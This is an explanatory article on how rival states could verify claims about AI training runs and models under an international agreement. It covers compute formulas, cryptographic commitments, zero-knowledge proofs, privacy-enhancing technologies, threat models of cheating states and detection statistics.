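# Proving claims about AI training and models to a rival: cryptographic and machine-learning techniques

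## What could one state ask another to prove about an AI model?

Verification of an AI agreement is any process by which member states check whether the others are keeping to it. In the simplest case, two rival states agree that neither will carry out a training run, the computation that produces an AI model, above a fixed amount of computing. Each must then convince the other that its runs stayed within the limit, without handing over its model, data or code. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty of this kind, for a coalition led by the United States and China, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The treaty prohibits training above 10^24 FLOP (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation on floating-point numbers) and requires approval and monitoring between 10^22 and 10^24. They concede that the political will for it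 does not yet exist.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) describes two roles in such checking. The prover makes a claim about its model or training run, and the verifier checks it. When a limit applies to both states, each plays both roles.

### What a training run produces

A large language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, which start out random. Engineers feed the model text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model predicts each next token. A program measures the error and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. Doing this once on a batch of text is called a step, and a large training run can take millions of steps. The developer occasionally saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights at that moment, so that a crash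 does not force the run to start over. Shorter rounds of training, called fine-tuning, usually follow to shape the model's behaviour. Running the finished model to produce outputs is called inference.

The weights are the most sensitive of these products. Llama 3.1 405B, a model from the American company Meta, has 405 billion of them, and at two bytes each, the file containing them fits on a single one-terabyte drive. Anyone who copies that file has the model, and Shavit (2023) adds in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, an early design for monitoring large training runs, that they can keep copying it undetected. Inspecting the building from outside cannot replace inspecting the file, because a harmless model and a dangerous one need the same hardware and differ at most in code and data.

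### How much compute a run used

A developer can estimate the compute of a run from two facts about it:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from counting operations. Passing one token forward through the model takes about one multiplication and one addition per weight, which makes 2. Working out the corrections on the way back costs about twice as much, which adds 4. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so

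6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

This matches the training budget in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) and is 38 times the limit in the draft treaty.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) also let developers calculate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds of use, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that speed achieved. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, put Meta's cluster at 16,384 Nvidia H100 data-centre chips. Those chips would take about 54 days to perform 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, given a peak of 989 trillion operations per second each and the 50% utilisation that the Commission assumes in its examples. The two methods are useful together for a verifier because the first relies on model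 size and token count, which are the prover's secrets, while the second relies on chips and days of operation, which leave physical traces.

Both depend on conventions that a treaty would have to set. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only part of the weights. *UberWeb* (2026), a study of training data that estimates the compute behind many open models, counts only those active parameters as P. Kimi K2, a Chinese model of this type, has roughly a trillion parameters, of which about 32 billion are active for any one token, so counting all of them would raise the estimate about thirtyfold. The Commission also had to decide which compute counts toward a training run. If a developer generates 100 artificial text samples and trains on the best 10, the compute used to generate all 100 counts, but if a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one (distillation), the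 compute used to train the larger one does not. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) notes that an agreement can set its threshold in total FLOP or in FLOP per second, which is a speed.

Compute thresholds already exist in law. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and it places extra duties on the provider. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The provider can estimate the figure by any method, as long as the result is, in its "best judgement", accurate to within 30%. A company that used 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP could therefore report 8 × 10^24, which is below the threshold, and stay within the margin. In the United States, an executive order used a threshold of 10^26 FLOP until President Trump revoked it in 2025.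 Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues point out that both regimes relied on self-reporting because no technical means of checking a training run was available.

A company has more reason to report honestly on its own models when a regulator can penalize it. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. A state has no such powers over a rival, so it needs evidence that is convincing without them.

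### Seven kinds of claim

Shavit's list of what a verifier may want to know includes compute, properties of the training data, the settings of the run and the model's test scores. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) adds claims about models in use. The claims fall into seven kinds.

| Claim | A rule that would depend on it |
|---|---|
| How much compute the run used | No training run exceeds 10^24 FLOP |
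| What data the model learned from | The training text contains no code for cyberattacks |
| By what procedure the developer trained it | Reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, makes up at most an agreed share of the steps |
| Which model is running | The model that answers the public is the one that passed the safety tests |
| Where a model came from | The model is not an altered copy of a restricted one |
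| How the model scored on a test | The model stays below an agreed score on questions about weapons |
| That nothing undeclared exists | The state has carried out no other large training run |

A single rule can combine several of these. In one of Shavit's examples, a model that has had more than a set amount of reinforcement learning on writing code may not score above a set limit on certain tests. To check that rule, a verifier needs to know the training procedure, the amount of compute and the test score, all for the same model. Baker and colleagues treat the question of whether a rule captures the danger as unsolved, because a training run can stay below an agreed number of operations and still produce a harmful model.

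The last claim in the table, that nothing undeclared exists, differs from the others because it gives the verifier nothing to examine. Every other claim concerns something the prover has put forward, such as a run, a file of weights or an answer, which the verifier can ask questions about. Harack and colleagues call this an asymmetric burden of proof, because a state can demonstrate a capability it has but cannot demonstrate that it lacks one. For example, a state can describe in full what one research team does and still have great difficulty showing that no other team exists.

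In Shavit's design, a state rules out other training runs partly by proving which runs did take place. The number of chips is limited, and a chip that was provably busy with declared work was not doing anything else. The accounting has to cover nearly every chip, though. If a state explains the use of 95,000 out of 100,000 H100s, the other 5,000, at half their peak speed, would reach 10^24 FLOP in less than five days. The accounting also leaves out any chips the verifier doesn't know about, and finding those depends on inspectors and intelligence services as much as on mathematics.

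### Committing to a dataset and opening one item

Nearly all the techniques for the other six claims start from the same tool, a way to fix a secret now and answer questions about it later. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, such as 32 bytes for the common function SHA-256. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash, or to work back from a hash to an unknown file.

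A commitment is a short value of this sort that the prover hands over in advance. It must bind the prover, so that the prover cannot later swap the file, and hide the file's contents from the verifier. A hash of the file alone is binding but not always hiding, because a verifier who can guess the contents can hash the guess and compare. The prover therefore adds a long random number to the file before hashing it.

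For a dataset of eight documents, the prover hashes each document together with a separate random number, which gives eight hashes. It joins these in pairs and hashes each pair, leaving four hashes, then repeats the process to get two and finally one, called the root. This structure is a Merkle tree. The prover sends the verifier the 32-byte root and keeps everything else.

A month later the verifier asks to see document 3. The prover sends four things:

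- document 3 and its random number
- the hash of document 4
- the hash that covers documents 1 and 2
- the hash that covers documents 5 to 8

The verifier hashes document 3, joins the result to the hash of document 4 and hashes again, then repeats this with the other two values. If the final result equals the root, document 3 was in the dataset when the prover committed to it, at that position and in exactly that form. The verifier learns nothing about the contents of the other seven documents. Even for a billion documents, the prover sends only thirty hashes, which total less than a kilobyte.

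The same example shows what cryptographers require of a proof. Completeness means that an honest prover with a true claim passes, which always happens here because the hashes match. Soundness means that a false claim passes only with a stated, small probability. To pass off a different document as document 3, the prover would need to find two inputs with the same hash, and the chance of that is negligible.

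For a claim about the whole dataset, the probability that a false claim passes can be much larger. Suppose the prover claims that no document contains banned material, and the verifier opens 300 documents chosen at random after the prover has committed to the dataset. If 1% of the documents contain banned material, all 300 will be clean with probability 0.99^300, or about 5%. Whether that is low enough depends on what the verifier can assume about the prover's willingness to risk being caught.

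Opening a document does not meet the third requirement, because the verifier reads it. A zero-knowledge proof would convince the verifier that the committed document 3 contains no banned phrase and reveal nothing else about it. "Nothing else" means precisely that the verifier, told only that the statement is true, could have produced everything the prover sent on its own.

*zkLLMPoT* (2026), a scheme for language models, divides each claim into a public statement and a secret witness. The statement contains the model's architecture, the test texts, a commitment to the weights and the claimed result, while the witness contains the weights and intermediate calculations. A state that used this scheme would therefore reveal its model's architecture before any proof began, even if it regarded the architecture as secret.

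A commitment also cannot show by itself that the prover trained on the committed data. The prover could commit to eight harmless documents and train on eight others. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would have the developer commit to its dataset, starting weights and architecture before training starts, which prevents it from inventing them afterwards. The verifier would still have to establish that the training run used them.

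### The families of technique

The proposed techniques differ mainly in how they tie a commitment to what happened on the chips.

In proof-of-learning, the prover keeps a training transcript of the checkpoints, data order, settings and random seeds. The verifier re-runs parts of the training to see whether they produce the same weights. The verifier can also check whether the prover's answers came from a particular model by re-running a sample of the prover's inference on the committed weights and comparing the outputs.

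With a zero-knowledge proof, the verifier checks a mathematical proof instead of re-running the computation. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) sorts these proofs into three types: proofs that a committed model produced a given output, proofs that each training step was correct, and audits that certify one property of the training without proving all of its arithmetic.

Forensic tests examine a model's finished weights for traces of how the developer made it. Fingerprints are features of a model's weights or behaviour that its derivatives keep and unrelated models lack, so they are evidence about where a model came from.

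The main proposal for proving test scores uses secure hardware. The verifier's test runs on the prover's model inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip that isolates code and data from the machine's operator. The chip signs a statement identifying the code it ran, a process called remote attestation.

Monitoring devices at a data centre can supply evidence that does not come from the prover. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a scheme in which the verifier hashes and timestamps all traffic in and out of a data centre, and the prover must later show that its declared work accounts for that traffic. The scheme covers undeclared work in a known data centre, but not work on computers hidden elsewhere.

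## How can a checker learn one answer and nothing else?

A commitment fixes what the prover has, but the verifier still needs an answer about it. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) describes a general framework for getting such answers. A system has structured transparency to the extent that it enforces rules, set in advance, about who learns what, when, and what they can do with it. A secret ballot is an old example, because the public learns the totals but not how anyone voted.

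### Why ordinary disclosure gives away too much

The copy problem is that anyone who receives a copy of information can use it for any purpose. A state that received its rival's training data to search it for information about pathogens could also train its own model on that data.

The bundling problem is that one fact often can't be proved without revealing others. A driving licence proves its holder's age, but it also shows their name and address, and a date of birth cut out of the card would convince nobody. Similarly, a state that opens its dataset to prove that something is absent reveals everything the dataset contains.

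Two states could give the data to an inspectorate they both trust, but the inspectorate would then know both sides' secrets, and somebody would have to oversee it. Trask and colleagues call this the recursive oversight problem. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023) adds the edit problem, in which the holder can alter information before passing it on and the recipient cannot tell.

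The framework has five parts:

- Input privacy: people can process information without being able to read it.
- Output privacy: the recipient of an answer cannot work back from it to the information behind it.
- Input verification: the recipient can check where the information came from, and sometimes other facts about it, such as its date.
- Output verification: the recipient can check that the computation was the agreed one and ran correctly.
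- Flow governance: everyone with a stake in the information has a guarantee that its use will stay within the agreed purpose, which includes control over who may change the rules.

Trask and colleagues compare these to a letter. The envelope provides input privacy, and leaving personal details out of the text provides output privacy. The signature verifies the input, a wax seal shows that nobody has tampered with the letter, and a safe with a combination lock governs who can open it.

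### Computing on hidden data

In secure multi-party computation, several parties calculate a result from their secrets without showing them to each other. Suppose three states want to know how many AI chips they have in total. The first has 40,000. It splits this number into three random pieces that add up to it, such as 15,000, −30,000 and 55,000, keeps one and sends one to each of the others. The other two states do the same. Each state then adds up the three pieces it holds and publishes the sum, and the three sums add up to the total. A real system draws the pieces from a range so large that nobody can learn anything about the original number from a single piece.

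With only two states, the same method would protect the inputs during the calculation but fail to provide output privacy, since each state could subtract its own number from the total to learn the other's. The method gives a verifier an answer that depends on both sides' secrets, but it does not show that the first state really has 40,000 chips.

Homomorphic encryption lets one party calculate with encrypted numbers it cannot read. In some schemes, multiplying two encrypted numbers gives an encryption of their sum. A verifier could send the prover an encrypted question, and the prover would compute an encrypted answer from its own data without learning the question. The verifier would then decrypt the answer. Trask and colleagues note that homomorphic encryption requires heavy computation even for simple tasks, while multi-party computation requires less but makes the parties exchange many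 more messages. Multi-party computation has handled large datasets for years. In a study completed in 2015, Estonian researchers used it to link 10 million tax records to 60,000 education records, according to *National Statistics, Education and Transport*, a British government list of use cases.

Differential privacy protects the answer. A program adds random noise to each result, so that nobody can tell whether any single record was in the data. Formally, take any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record. For every set S of possible answers, the program M must satisfy

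P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S].

The number ε sets the strength of the protection. At ε = 0.1, adding or removing one record changes the probability of any answer by at most about 11%. To count records at that setting, the standard method adds noise with an average size of 10. This suits a verifier who asks whether biology makes up more than 1% of a billion documents, because an error of 10 documents does not matter. It is useless for finding out whether the data contains one banned document, because the noise hides the presence of any single document.

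### Searching a rival's data for pathogen sequences

Suppose an agreement bans a list of pathogen sequences from training data, and one state asks whether its rival's dataset contains any of them. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) notes that some developers already try to remove such data to limit what their models can do with viruses. The two states would first have to negotiate the list. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) quotes a researcher who says no expert-backed guidance exists on which data is dangerous, so developers make their own guesses. The list is also sensitive, because a state that read it would know how to get around it.

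*A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024) describes SecureDNA, a working system that handles a similar problem. It lets companies that make DNA to order check each order against a secret list of hazards. Researchers at American, European, Israeli and Chinese institutions developed it and tested it on 67 million base pairs (the letters of DNA) from providers in the United States, Europe and China.

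For input privacy, the two states could borrow SecureDNA's matching method. Each side cuts its sequences into short windows and hashes them. An ordinary hash would not hide the windows, because short sequences are easy to guess, so SecureDNA uses a hash that depends on a secret key split among several servers. The sender masks each window with a random number before the servers apply the key, so the servers never see the sequence. A database then compares the hashes. This specialised form of multi-party computation is cheap. Baum and colleagues estimate that $50,000 of server hardware could screen several trillion base pairs a year.

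Output privacy depends on how much the database reports. The states could limit its answer to a single yes or no for the whole dataset. If it listed every match, the verifier would learn which organisms the rival's scientists work on and how much data they have on each.

Input verification is the hardest part to carry over. Baum and colleagues assume that a DNA maker wants to avoid producing hazards, and they acknowledge that one who does not can usually skip the screening. A state that has trained on banned sequences would want to submit a cleaned copy of its data. To prevent this, the prover could commit to the dataset before training and later give a zero-knowledge proof that the hashed windows came from the committed data. Without that proof, and evidence that the training run used the committed data, a "no" applies only to the file the prover chose to submit. Signatures from a data supplier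 would not be enough, because proof of where data came from is not proof that it is correct, as Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*.

The prover needs input verification too. A dishonest verifier could add passages from the prover's secret documents to the list and learn whether the dataset contains them. Experts whom both states accept could inspect the list and sign it.

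SecureDNA's database supports output verification by issuing a signed, dated statement of how many windows it checked and which version of the list it checked them against. The verifier could compare that number with the size of the committed dataset. If the prover ran the comparison on its own machines, it could attach a zero-knowledge proof that it did so correctly. Without that proof, it could skip the search and report that it found nothing.

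Splitting the key can provide flow governance by requiring both states to take part in any search. For example, each state could run two of four servers, with three needed for a search. A state that controlled three servers could hash every possible window and decode both the dataset and the list. The prover could block a search by switching off its servers, but the verifier would notice.

### How much repeated questions reveal

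Even a yes or no gives something away, and the amounts add up. Suppose a verifier knows that a model's training data came to less than 16,000 billion tokens, and it may ask whether the number exceeds any figure it names. It starts with 8,000 billion, and each answer halves the remaining range. After 14 questions the range is

16,000 billion ÷ 2^14 ≈ 0.98 billion tokens.

For Llama 3.1 405B, 14 answers would thus have given the token count to within a billion. A verifier who also knew the run's total compute could then work out the number of parameters.

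A checker who gets k yes/no answers can distinguish at most 2^k possibilities. The weights of that model take up about 6.5 trillion bits, so nobody could extract them in full with a few hundred questions. But a hundred questions are enough to find seven numbers as precisely as the token count above, and some of a developer's most valuable secrets are single numbers like that.

An agreement therefore has to limit the number of questions and fix their wording in advance. In the pathogen case, a verifier who could submit a new list each time could halve the candidates with each question, and so identify which one of 1,000 pathogens was in the data after 10 questions. The limit also has to cover all verifiers together, because allies can pool their answers.

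Differential privacy provides a way to track the total privacy loss from successive answers. Their ε values add up, so ten questions at ε = 0.1 bring the total to 1, and the data owner can refuse further questions once the total reaches an agreed budget. When LinkedIn opened data on its recommendation algorithm to outside researchers, its data managers set a budget for each researcher, according to OpenDP, a project that makes software for differential privacy.

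### What the pilots tested

The LinkedIn study was part of a pilot by the nonprofit OpenMined. Everyone who wrote the 2020 framework except Allan Dafoe was affiliated with OpenMined. OpenMined's software, PySyft, lets a researcher write code using mock data. The data owner reviews the code and runs it on the real data, and the researcher receives only the result.

The pilot, which ended in November 2023, belonged to the Christchurch Call, an alliance of governments and online platforms formed after a terrorist killed 51 people at two New Zealand mosques in 2019. Four outside researchers sent questions to LinkedIn and the French video platform Dailymotion, according to the British government case study *OpenMined*. The LinkedIn data alone had about 70 million rows. OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing* reports that the researchers found the top 10% of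 Dailymotion's videos received 75% of its recommendations, while LinkedIn spread its recommendations more evenly. Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, add that Dailymotion's algorithms did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos.

The researchers learned this without seeing the data, so the pilot did well on input and output privacy. It was much weaker on verification and governance. Beers and Toner note that the owners could refuse any question. They leave it to future versions to add checks that would stop an owner from deleting records or swapping the audited model for another.

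Government agencies have also tried the software across borders. In 2024 Statistics Canada matched records with Italy's statistical office and then with the US Census Bureau, over a network hosted by a United Nations laboratory for privacy technology. OpenMined's *Bridging Borders, Protecting Privacy* reports that the only result released from the US–Canadian match was a count of 813 records. It describes matching people by name, date of birth and address, but a Census Bureau presentation, *A New Model for International, Privacy-Preserving Data Science* (Mitchell 2024), lists open trade data for this phase. Both sources put private data in a later phase, so the test showed that the connection worked without putting any secrets at risk. Mitchell adds that such tools are often still in pre-production development.

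An earlier United Nations pilot, announced in 2022, came closer to what a treaty would need. Statistical offices used multi-party computation and differential privacy to compare one country's recorded exports with its partner's recorded imports, at first on public data. OpenMined's *Syft featured in Guide on PETs in Official Statistics* explains that the aim was to find discrepancies. Two countries record the same shipment separately, so each record is a check on the other. This provides some of the input verification that the Christchurch pilot lacked. States could compare sales and purchases of AI chips in the same way, but this would not expose a buyer and seller who had agreed on false figures.

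In March 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed a research agreement with OpenMined to develop AI evaluations that keep the model, data or test questions confidential (NIST, *Announcement*, 2026). In August, Google DeepMind (2026) announced a test of this kind using secure hardware.

### Would the tools hold against a hostile state?

One can object that the framework sorts tools by purpose without showing that any of them would withstand a hostile state. Some of its examples assume cooperation. Trask and colleagues think a scheme to study household energy use probably doesn't need verification, because no party has a reason to falsify the data. Under an arms agreement, the prover may have a very strong reason to falsify it. The pilots did not test the tools against a hostile party either, since every participant wanted them to succeed.

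Sound mathematics is also not enough, because the software around it can have flaws. *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues, 2025) reports no break in SecureDNA's cryptography, but it describes weaknesses in the surrounding software, including one that affected the limits on queries, which the developers have since fixed. A state's intelligence service could look for such flaws with far more resources and would not report them.

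Trask and colleagues accept that the tools are "not complete solutions" and expect to combine them with legal and institutional measures. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, proposes combining cryptography, hardware and measurements from outside. It says that statements from trusted hardware are probably not enough on their own against a state that controls the data centre, and that many of the approaches are not ready for use at scale.

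To reply this way is to concede much of the objection. The framework is a useful checklist, and applying it shows that the Christchurch pilot lacked input verification, but the security of each tool needs its own proof. Combining tools helps only if a single deception cannot defeat all of them. If a prover submits a false dataset, a private search, a proof that the search ran correctly and a split key would all fail to expose it, because all three would work correctly on the wrong data. A power meter outside the data centre does not depend on that dataset, so it might still detect a training run that the prover had not declared.

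## How strong must a proof be when the other side may cheat?

The strength a proof needs depends on what the other side can do and how much it is willing to risk. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the American nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, starts from the hardest case. The prover is a government that colludes with all its country's companies, so no honest cloud provider or chip maker is left to report a violation. The verifier is also a state backed by its companies, and it wants to steal the prover's weights, code and training data. Both have the most advanced hacking abilities in the world.

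### What each side can attack

| Target | A cheating prover could | A spying verifier could |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Replace a chip in a monitoring device with a doctored copy | Install a monitoring device that leaks secrets through the timing of its signals |
| Software | Hack the monitoring device so that it reports invented activity | Make the checking program fail on purpose, which can leak one bit each time |
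| Supply chains | Tamper with the verifier's equipment before or during installation | Tamper with the equipment that keeps the prover's data inside the building |
| Inspectors | Bribe an inspector to overlook a cable | Recruit an inspector or guard to carry data out |

Chips are especially hard to check. Cankaya cites researchers who planted a hidden flaw in a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon, not the circuit's layout. The flaw was nearly impossible to find, even with an electron microscope. So in Cankaya's design, each state trusts only chips made in its own country. Both states use their own chips to run the same check, and the result leaves the building only if both get the same one.

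If a prover switches off a monitoring device, the verifier will notice that the hashes have stopped arriving. To cheat undetected, the prover has to make the device send plausible false hashes. To guard against corrupt inspectors, the prover can insist on teams of people from different backgrounds who watch one another. But a state can also build a replica of the whole system, rehearse attacks on it in secret and use only one that works reliably.

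### Three standards of security

Cryptographic soundness holds even against a cheater who does not mind getting caught. Designers commonly aim to keep the probability that a false claim passes below 2^−128, or about 1 in 3 × 10^38.

A weaker standard is enough against a covert adversary, a party that will cheat only if it expects not to get caught. The cryptographers Aumann and Lindell described this model in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*. As Cankaya summarises it, the threat of detection deters cheating when

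d × C > G.

Here d is the probability of detection, C is the cheater's loss if caught, and G is the expected gain from cheating. If a state would lose 20 times as much from being caught as it could gain from cheating, any detection probability above 5% is enough to deter it.

A protocol's designer can calculate d, but C and G depend on politics. If G is larger than C, even certain detection will not deter a state. This could happen with AI because, as *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out, a large enough lead might give one state a lasting and decisive advantage. Detection also has to come before the cheater has secured that advantage.

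Incentive security requires only that cheating leave the prover no better off than honest work. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proposes it for blockchains on which a prover earns a reward for training a model. The prover's gain from cheating is the computing it saves by skipping part of the work. Random checks catch bigger shortcuts more often, so the expected penalty rises with the gain. This guarantee does not carry over to a treaty, because a state that hides a training run wants a military or economic advantage and would willingly use extra computing to get it.

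### The chance of catching a cheat

The calculation for 300 documents opened from a dataset extends to samples of any size. Suppose the prover has divided the record of a training run into segments and forged a fraction f of them. If the verifier checks k random segments, all of them are honest with probability (1 − f)^k, so it finds at least one forgery with probability

1 − (1 − f)^k.

With 1% of the segments forged and 300 checked, this is about 95%. Cankaya gives the results for other sample sizes:

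| Segments checked | Chance of detection if 1% are forged | Chance of detection if 0.1% are forged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63% |
| 3,000 | Nearly 100% | 95% |

The total number of segments does not appear in the formula, so a verifier needs no more checks for a billion segments than for a million. For a 95% chance of detection, the verifier needs about 3/f checks.

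The deterrence condition then sets the minimum sample size. If the loss from being caught is 20 times the gain from cheating, six checks are enough to deter a prover from forging 1% of its segments. If the gain is 90% of the loss, the verifier needs 230 checks. Reducing the chance of missing the forgery to 2^−128 would take about 8,800 checks.

Even a weak audit is likely to catch a continuing violation if it is repeated often enough. If a daily audit has a 10% chance of catching the violation, the chance of catching it within 30 days is 96%.

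### Committing before the sample is drawn

The formula works only if the prover fixes its records before it knows which segments the verifier will check. Otherwise it could compute those 300 honestly and forge the rest. The prover therefore commits to every segment, for example with a Merkle tree, before the verifier draws the sample and asks the prover to open it. Cankaya counts a missing segment as a failed check, since the prover could otherwise claim to have lost the forged ones.

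The prover may worry that the verifier will choose the most secret segments instead of random ones. To prevent this, the two can draw the sample together. Each commits to a random number, both reveal their numbers, and the sum determines the sample. Neither can steer the result, because each fixed its number before seeing the other's.

The verifier can also draw new samples years later and examine them with better software, so a cheater would have to anticipate what that software could find.

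The formula leaves out several ways to cheat:

- It covers only segments in the record, so it gives no information about a training run on hidden computers.
- It assumes that every check recognises a forgery. If checks miss half of all forgeries, the 95% in the example falls to 78%. If the prover has found a kind of forgery that always passes, no number of checks will help.
- It treats all segments alike. If one forged segment in a million is enough to do harm, 300 checks will find it with a probability of only 0.03%.

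Cankaya leaves open how large a hidden violation would have to be to matter.

### Telling a fault from a violation

A failed check can have an innocent cause, such as a cosmic ray flipping a bit in a computer's memory. From the mismatched hash alone, the verifier can't tell a flipped bit from a swapped model. Rerunning the check on another machine will remove the mismatch if the fault happened during the check, but if the bit flipped during the original training run, the mismatch will recur every time, as it would with a forgery.

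Even rare faults add up over many checks, and Cankaya expects the verifier to screen millions of workloads a day. If one honest workload in a million fails its check, a million checks a day will produce about 365 false alarms a year. If the verifier also caught one real violation that year, that alarm would be one of about 366.

This weakens deterrence, because a cheater can blame a malfunction. Let q be the probability that the verifier treats a detected violation as deliberate and acts on it. The condition becomes

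d × q × C > G.

Suppose the detection probability is 95% and the loss from getting caught is ten times the gain from cheating, so d × q must exceed 10% to deter cheating. Cheating is not worthwhile if the verifier acts on every violation it detects, but it is if the verifier acts on only one in ten, because d × q is then 9.5%. If the verifier treated every mismatch as deliberate, however, false accusations would soon destroy the agreement. Cankaya cites the mistaken intelligence about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq as an example of this danger.

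Cankaya proposes that the two states first test the system to learn which faults are typical. They would also agree on a series of steps, each disclosing more than the last, that ends in a finding of either error or malice. The number of faults would also need a limit, because the verifier could cause faults on purpose to leak information. Cankaya does not try to settle what an investigation would involve, which is partly a political question.

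Daley imagines an agreement in which a joint secretariat compares records of chip use with chip inventories and other monitoring. If the evidence suggests a violation, the secretariat would ask for access. The United States and China would agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what happens after one.

### How long a proof has to last

A proof has to be sound only when the verifier checks it. If someone learns to forge such proofs in 2040, a proof that the verifier accepted in 2026 is still good evidence, provided nobody could forge it in 2026. A commitment, however, has to stay binding for as long as the verifier may ask the prover to open it.

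Secrecy may have to last for decades, because a rival can store everything it receives and attack it with future methods. The US National Security Agency says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*).

No commitment can be both perfectly hiding and perfectly binding. If a commitment hides its contents even from a computer of unlimited power, it must be consistent with every possible content, and such a computer could open it as any of them. Secrecy usually has to last longer than protection against forgery, so it makes sense to choose commitments and proofs that hide the secret unconditionally and rely on a mathematical assumption only to prevent forgery.

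The main types of zero-knowledge proof rely on different assumptions:

| Type of proof | What a forger would have to do | Effect of a large quantum computer |
|---|---|---|
| Based on elliptic curves (many of the shortest proofs) | Solve the discrete logarithm problem, which means recovering a secret multiplier from two points on a curve | Forgery becomes possible |
| Based on hashes (such as STARKs) | Find two inputs with the same hash | No practical attack known if the hash is long enough |
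| Based on lattices | Find unusually short distances in a grid with hundreds of dimensions | No practical attack known, but recent results reduce confidence in some types |

Cankaya notes that STARKs pay for their resistance to quantum computers with larger proofs.

Anthropic published the recent results on lattices on 30 November 2026. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of outside cryptographers, reviewed them in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). According to CIRG, the main result is a quantum attack on structured lattices, whose regular patterns make them more efficient to use. The attack is far too slow to break ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the American encryption and signature standards built on these lattices, because it would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. The US standards agency, NIST (2026), remains confident in both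 standards.

CIRG nevertheless expects the attack to improve. It also explains that the attack's advantage grows with the size of each structured component. Both standards keep that size fixed, so a proof system that uses larger components would need its own assessment. Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, and some of its results strengthen the case for them.

Two days later, US agencies warned of separate discoveries that affect "some cryptographic systems currently in use". Anthropic (2026) said in a joint statement with OpenAI that both companies had found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics, and that these do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Soghoian (2026) points out in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the government has not said which systems are at risk. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*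 that the companies will not publish their methods.

A state choosing a proof system today therefore cannot tell whether the discoveries affect elliptic-curve proofs. Hash-based proofs look safer because one of NIST's post-quantum standards, SLH-DSA, relies on hash functions alone.

A prover's own laboratories could also know of a weakness unknown to the verifier, which would make the promised 2^−128 meaningless. CIRG encourages combining schemes with different mathematical foundations. For example, a prover could give two proofs of the same claim, one based on hashes and one on lattices, so that a forger would have to break both. But a spy could learn the secret by breaking the secrecy of either proof, so both should hide it unconditionally.

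### Does planning for the worst case prevent agreement?

Some arms control specialists object to planning of this kind. In *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026), Panda and James McKeon advise AI researchers that good verification means avoiding worst-case thinking. They add that the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political.

Daley gives an example from early 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the ban needed inspections, which each side could also use for spying. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Daley argues that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and that neither came from a technical expert.

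The sampling calculation supports this. Suppose a state hid one secret test among 20 unexplained tremors in a year, and inspectors visited some of the sites at random. Three visits would have a 15% chance of finding the test, and seven would have a 35% chance. Three visits would be enough to deter the state if its loss from getting caught were more than about seven times its gain from the test, and seven would be enough if the loss were more than about three times the gain, but no instrument could have measured that ratio.

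The two sides also disagreed on other points, and the talks failed. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, and both countries kept conducting them for more than 25 years. A ban that covered underground tests, checked by three imperfect inspections a year, might well have restrained them more.

Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Quantify*, hold that an arms control agreement is only as strong as its ability to verify compliance. A verifier willing to accept some risk can justify making fewer checks, but no number of checks will catch a prover that has found an attack that always works. It therefore makes sense to assume the worst about a rival's abilities without demanding certainty. Cankaya does this, requiring only that any cheating be either very likely to be detected or too small to matter.

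Daley adds that each improvement in verification can make another problem worse. More checking can expose more secrets, while limits on checking leave doubts that domestic opponents can use to demand more checking. He considers a more modest agreement, in which states declare large training runs but may still carry them out. This should also make cheating less tempting, because a state that can train openly gains only surprise by hiding a run.

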